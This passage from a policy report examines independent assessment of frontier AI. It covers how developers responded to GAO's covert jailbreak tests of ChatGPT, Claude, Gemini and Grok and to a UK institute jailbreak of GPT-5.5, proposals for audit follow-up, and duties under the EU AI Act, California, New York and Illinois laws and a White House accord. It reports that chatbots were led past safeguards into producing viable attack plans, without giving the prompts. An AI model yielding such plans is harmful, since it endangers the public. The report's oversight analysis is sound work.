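| The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI changed its safeguards | Fairly strong as to cause, but no outsider confirmed that the change worked |

In the third and fourth cases, the developer changed its account of the risk but not the product. That can still matter, because a company that underestimates a danger may release a model it should have held back. None of the five cases shows a developer cancelling a release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions, but gave no example of a release delayed or cancelled because of one. A delay might never become public, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none has happened.

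It can be hard to trace a developer's change to a particular finding, as a government investigation shows. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and used the chatbots to create viable attack plans, with less than 12 hours of testing on each.

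All four companies replied in writing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI gave the most measurable answer. It reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. But a newer model might have done better even without GAO's tests, and OpenAI made the comparison itself. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, wrote that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, a statement that is probably too general to count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition.

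To avoid helping attackers, GAO withheld its prompts from the published report and did not reveal which chatbot had given which answers. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO did discuss more than 300 prompts with one of the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO had good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but every affected company needs them to reproduce the flaws and fix them reliably.

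Two of the companies removed parts of the GAO investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Any new controls at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack are more likely a response to the attack itself than to the assessment by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the attack on 21 July and announced the assessment eight days later. By the time it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, it had strong reasons to tighten its controls whatever the assessors found.

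### What a working follow-up would contain

According to GovAI, METR's early test of Anthropic's agent monitoring was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. A more reliable procedure would specify in advance who must deal with an assessor's findings, by when, and how outsiders will learn the result.

GovAI recommends that a senior employee responsible for safety be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. That person may not be able to repair a monitor, so the company would also need to assign each fix to a team. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes setting a deadline for every finding that requires a repair and recording which part of the company it affects.

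Under the same proposal, a company whose research failed an audit would have to pause the release of every system that depended on that research, including internal releases, until it had fixed the problem. The consequences would be greater for more severe failures and for units with other recent failures. Because these consequences could tempt staff to hide problems, the proposal would also protect individual researchers from retaliation.

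Under GovAI's milder approach, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government body if nothing else worked. Developers are more likely to accept this voluntarily, but a board can fail to act on a concern. A pause gives the company a much stronger reason to act. It also makes an assessor's mistake more damaging, so a company would need a quick way to appeal. The audit proposal includes an appeal to a review board, which can hear from both the auditors and those they audited.

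The company should also reply in writing. GovAI wants developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and how, and then to report their progress. OpenAI did the first part for gpt-oss when it explained why it declined some of METR's recommendations. A written reply also lets the company dispute a finding. In the GAO case, Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance, and GAO agreed.

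After the fix, the assessor needs to retest with both the original attack and variations on it. OpenAI's replay of the 325 requests was a weaker retest, because the company ran it and used the old requests. A fix can also stop working when the company changes something else. This is one of GovAI's reasons for preferring continuous assessment, in which assessors can see a fix completed and check later that it still works, whereas an assessor on a three-week visit may leave before the fix is made.

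The last part is a public record. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and an oversight body receive the full findings, while the public gets a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limitations. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the assessment record. For a jailbreak, a public entry might give the type of safeguard affected and the dates when the assessor reported the flaw, the company fixed it and the assessor retested it. Such entries would be of little use to an attacker, but Casper and colleagues could have used them to count repairs instead of announcements.

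### How other industries follow up

Casper and colleagues compared AI assessors with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers would respond more consistently if AI had formal procedures, modelled on those industries, for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. GovAI's proposal makes similar recommendations, but Casper co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for this conclusion. Brundage and colleagues had already found that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

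Regulators in several of these industries keep inspectors on site or send them without warning, and GovAI gives American examples. A meat plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and the main supervisor of national banks keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced at food and drug factories. An inspector who is always on site, or who might return at any time, can check whether an earlier problem has been fixed. METR's team at Anthropic could do the same, but only while Anthropic lets it stay.

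This comparison is a good reason to try such procedures, but it does not prove they would work for AI. Formal oversight has failed elsewhere, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The other industries can also tell more easily when a problem is fixed. An engineer can replace a cracked pipe and test the new one, whereas a developer that blocks one jailbreak should expect someone to find another.

Before a retest begins, assessors and developers would have to agree on what counts as fixed. The UK institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The institute and the developer might have agreed to close the finding if the same experts, with the same access, failed to develop another in 60 hours. A stricter standard would give more assurance but take more of the experts' time, and assessors often have only days before a release.

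## What laws and public commitments require

Most laws on advanced AI require developers to publish information about how they manage risk, but few require them to let an outsider check it. Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits, starting in 2028. The table separates duties to publish or report from duties to undergo assessment.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Duties to publish or report | Duties to be assessed | Start | Consequence of a breach |
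|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, although the code covers only signatories | Documents for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Under the code, independent tests for serious risks, with two exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
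| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers of frontier models | Safety framework, reports on new models, and serious incidents within 15 days | None | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | None | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York | Annual audit of compliance from January 2028 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks | The same as New York |
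| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None | Independent assessment of the company's controls | September 2026 | None |

### Publishing without being assessed

The three state laws use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

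*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators.

Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential. Officials could learn from them about models that the public never sees, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, but each developer writes its own.

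New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement and replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

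The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has slightly stronger enforcement than California's law. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that developers fund and that can write rules. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The text doesn't mention audits among these, so it is doubtful that the office could impose audits by itself.

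*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the department lacks the necessary expertise. It also points out that a developer that hired "cursory tick-box consultants" could satisfy the law as well as one that hired rigorous evaluators. The text of the law supports the second criticism, because it sets no qualifications for outside assessors and does not require developers to give regulators the assessors' reports.

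### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

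From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the terms:

- The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result.
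- The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
- The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
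- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders attack every model's safeguards before release, then skips this for one model. The auditor should report the deviation, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty because the developer broke its own framework. If the framework had not included that promise, the auditor might have nothing to report.

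The Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company accepts too much risk. NPR could therefore report in autumn 2026, after the law had passed, that no law yet required third-party evaluations.

The law leaves room for weak audits. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI developers. The law does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether it would exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products. It also does not create a body to license auditors or inspect their work. The developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report, and the law entitles state officials only to the redacted copy.

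The penalties are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A company that skipped its first audit could therefore pay no more than $1 million, about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent.

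### Europe's conditional commitment

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not require outsiders to do the testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. They can also skip them if they start looking early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when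 deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Koivula and Tlaie write that the code requires independent assessments in certain situations, while NPR reports that the EU only recommends them. Both accounts can be right because signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs takes on the commitment, but one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, can show by other means that it complies with the Act, which is the law the fines enforce.

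The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could become important because the field is so small. The European think tank interface recommends that the EU's AI Office and member states use grants and competitions to build up a market of assessors. It also wants governments to consider expanding their own testing, and gives Britain's and France's institutes as examples. More assessors would make it harder for a developer to say that nobody suitable was available.

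### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the company leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

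The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord. Companies are to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work as intended. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

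As in Illinois, the outside assessor mainly checks whether the company's own controls work. The clause on outside assessment doesn't set minimum access or qualifications for assessors, or require publication. Signatories could satisfy it with very different arrangements, and the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI already differ greatly.

The accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding", Eastland reports. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people, according to AP. Neither the overseer nor the committee could fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

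### Proposals for going further

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps two or three months, before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but a revenue threshold like those in state laws would exempt most small companies.

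OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing its requirements without giving the order in which they must happen. The most important requirements, including the audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. For example, an auditor can't judge a company against a national standard until somebody has written one. Illinois could face the same problem in 2028.

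The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in Congress dated 2 June 2026, covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections in one part, and has a section on CAISI. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law required substantially equivalent audits, but that condition would not bind Congress, which could override state laws.

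Other proposals concern the assessors. Fathom and its allies want governments to license private "independent verification organisations" to certify that models meet particular requirements. California state senator Jerry McNerney and assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in June that they were coordinating two bills to set standards for outside assessments (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026).

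Koivula and Tlaie would begin with standards for methods, impartiality and sufficient evidence, and then have recognised bodies accredit assessors who meet them. The list of approved methods would change with the technology. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) discusses policy options for AI assurance as a profession. In established professions such as accountancy, individual practitioners usually have to pass exams and can lose their licence for misconduct.

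Someone would still have to supervise the licensed firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit for this, while others suggest FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers, as a model. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry funding would create conflicts of interest. It also asks whether such a body would have guaranteed access to models. Without it, the supervisor would need each developer's permission, which is also a weakness of today's assessors.

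### Government, private auditors or the companies

Government assessors have national-security knowledge and don't need fees from developers, but their work can be as secret as the companies'. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House declined to publish the framework for its voluntary model reviews, after going over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. In September, a coalition urged the president to release it in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Some details of the tests should stay secret, but outsiders need at least the criteria to know what a favourable review means.

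Government policy can also change quickly. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the president ended an earlier form of review 17 months before the June order. Trump delayed a more demanding version after industry objected.

Private auditors can specialise, pay higher salaries and work in several countries, and supporters argue that they would adapt faster than a central regulator. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison supports public supervision more than government testing, because the companies run most of the trials and the FDA reviews the results.

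Supervision also brings political risks. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many safety assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has many supporters who favour slower AI development. If a government licensed auditors, it could exclude competent critics because of their views. An independent licensing body with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

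The case for leaving assessment to companies is that they know their systems best and that the science is immature. A law that fixed today's tests in place could make developers spend time on poor measurements. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Robin Jia, also at the university, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

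Private auditors under public supervision seem the best choice for routine governance checks, since governments would struggle to staff these checks and companies can't credibly check themselves. Tests that depend on classified knowledge still need government assessors. The companies' argument is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of legislation, but a law can require an audit and leave the methods to a body that updates them.

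### How a mandate can go wrong

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, supports careful policy on outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could do harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says such a system could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

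The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition would not cover 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations, or discrimination in hiring or lending. A law on catastrophes can reasonably leave these harms to other laws, but the public may assume that an "AI safety audit" covers them.

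A narrow scope can also make an audit a formality. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT judges that its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the software too little weight for the law to apply, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

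Some proposals for licensed auditors would give certified developers a defence against lawsuits, which could do harm if audits are superficial. An auditor might read a company's policy on filters but never check whether the filters run. If the filters failed and someone was hurt, the company could use its certificate to defend itself in court. The victim would be worse off than if there had been no audit, and developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

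California, New York and Illinois avoided this by making the duties they impose additional to those under other laws. New York and Illinois also state that their laws do not limit existing rights or remedies. A legislature that wanted to reward audits could limit the protection to the claims an auditor tested, and withdraw it if the company withheld evidence.
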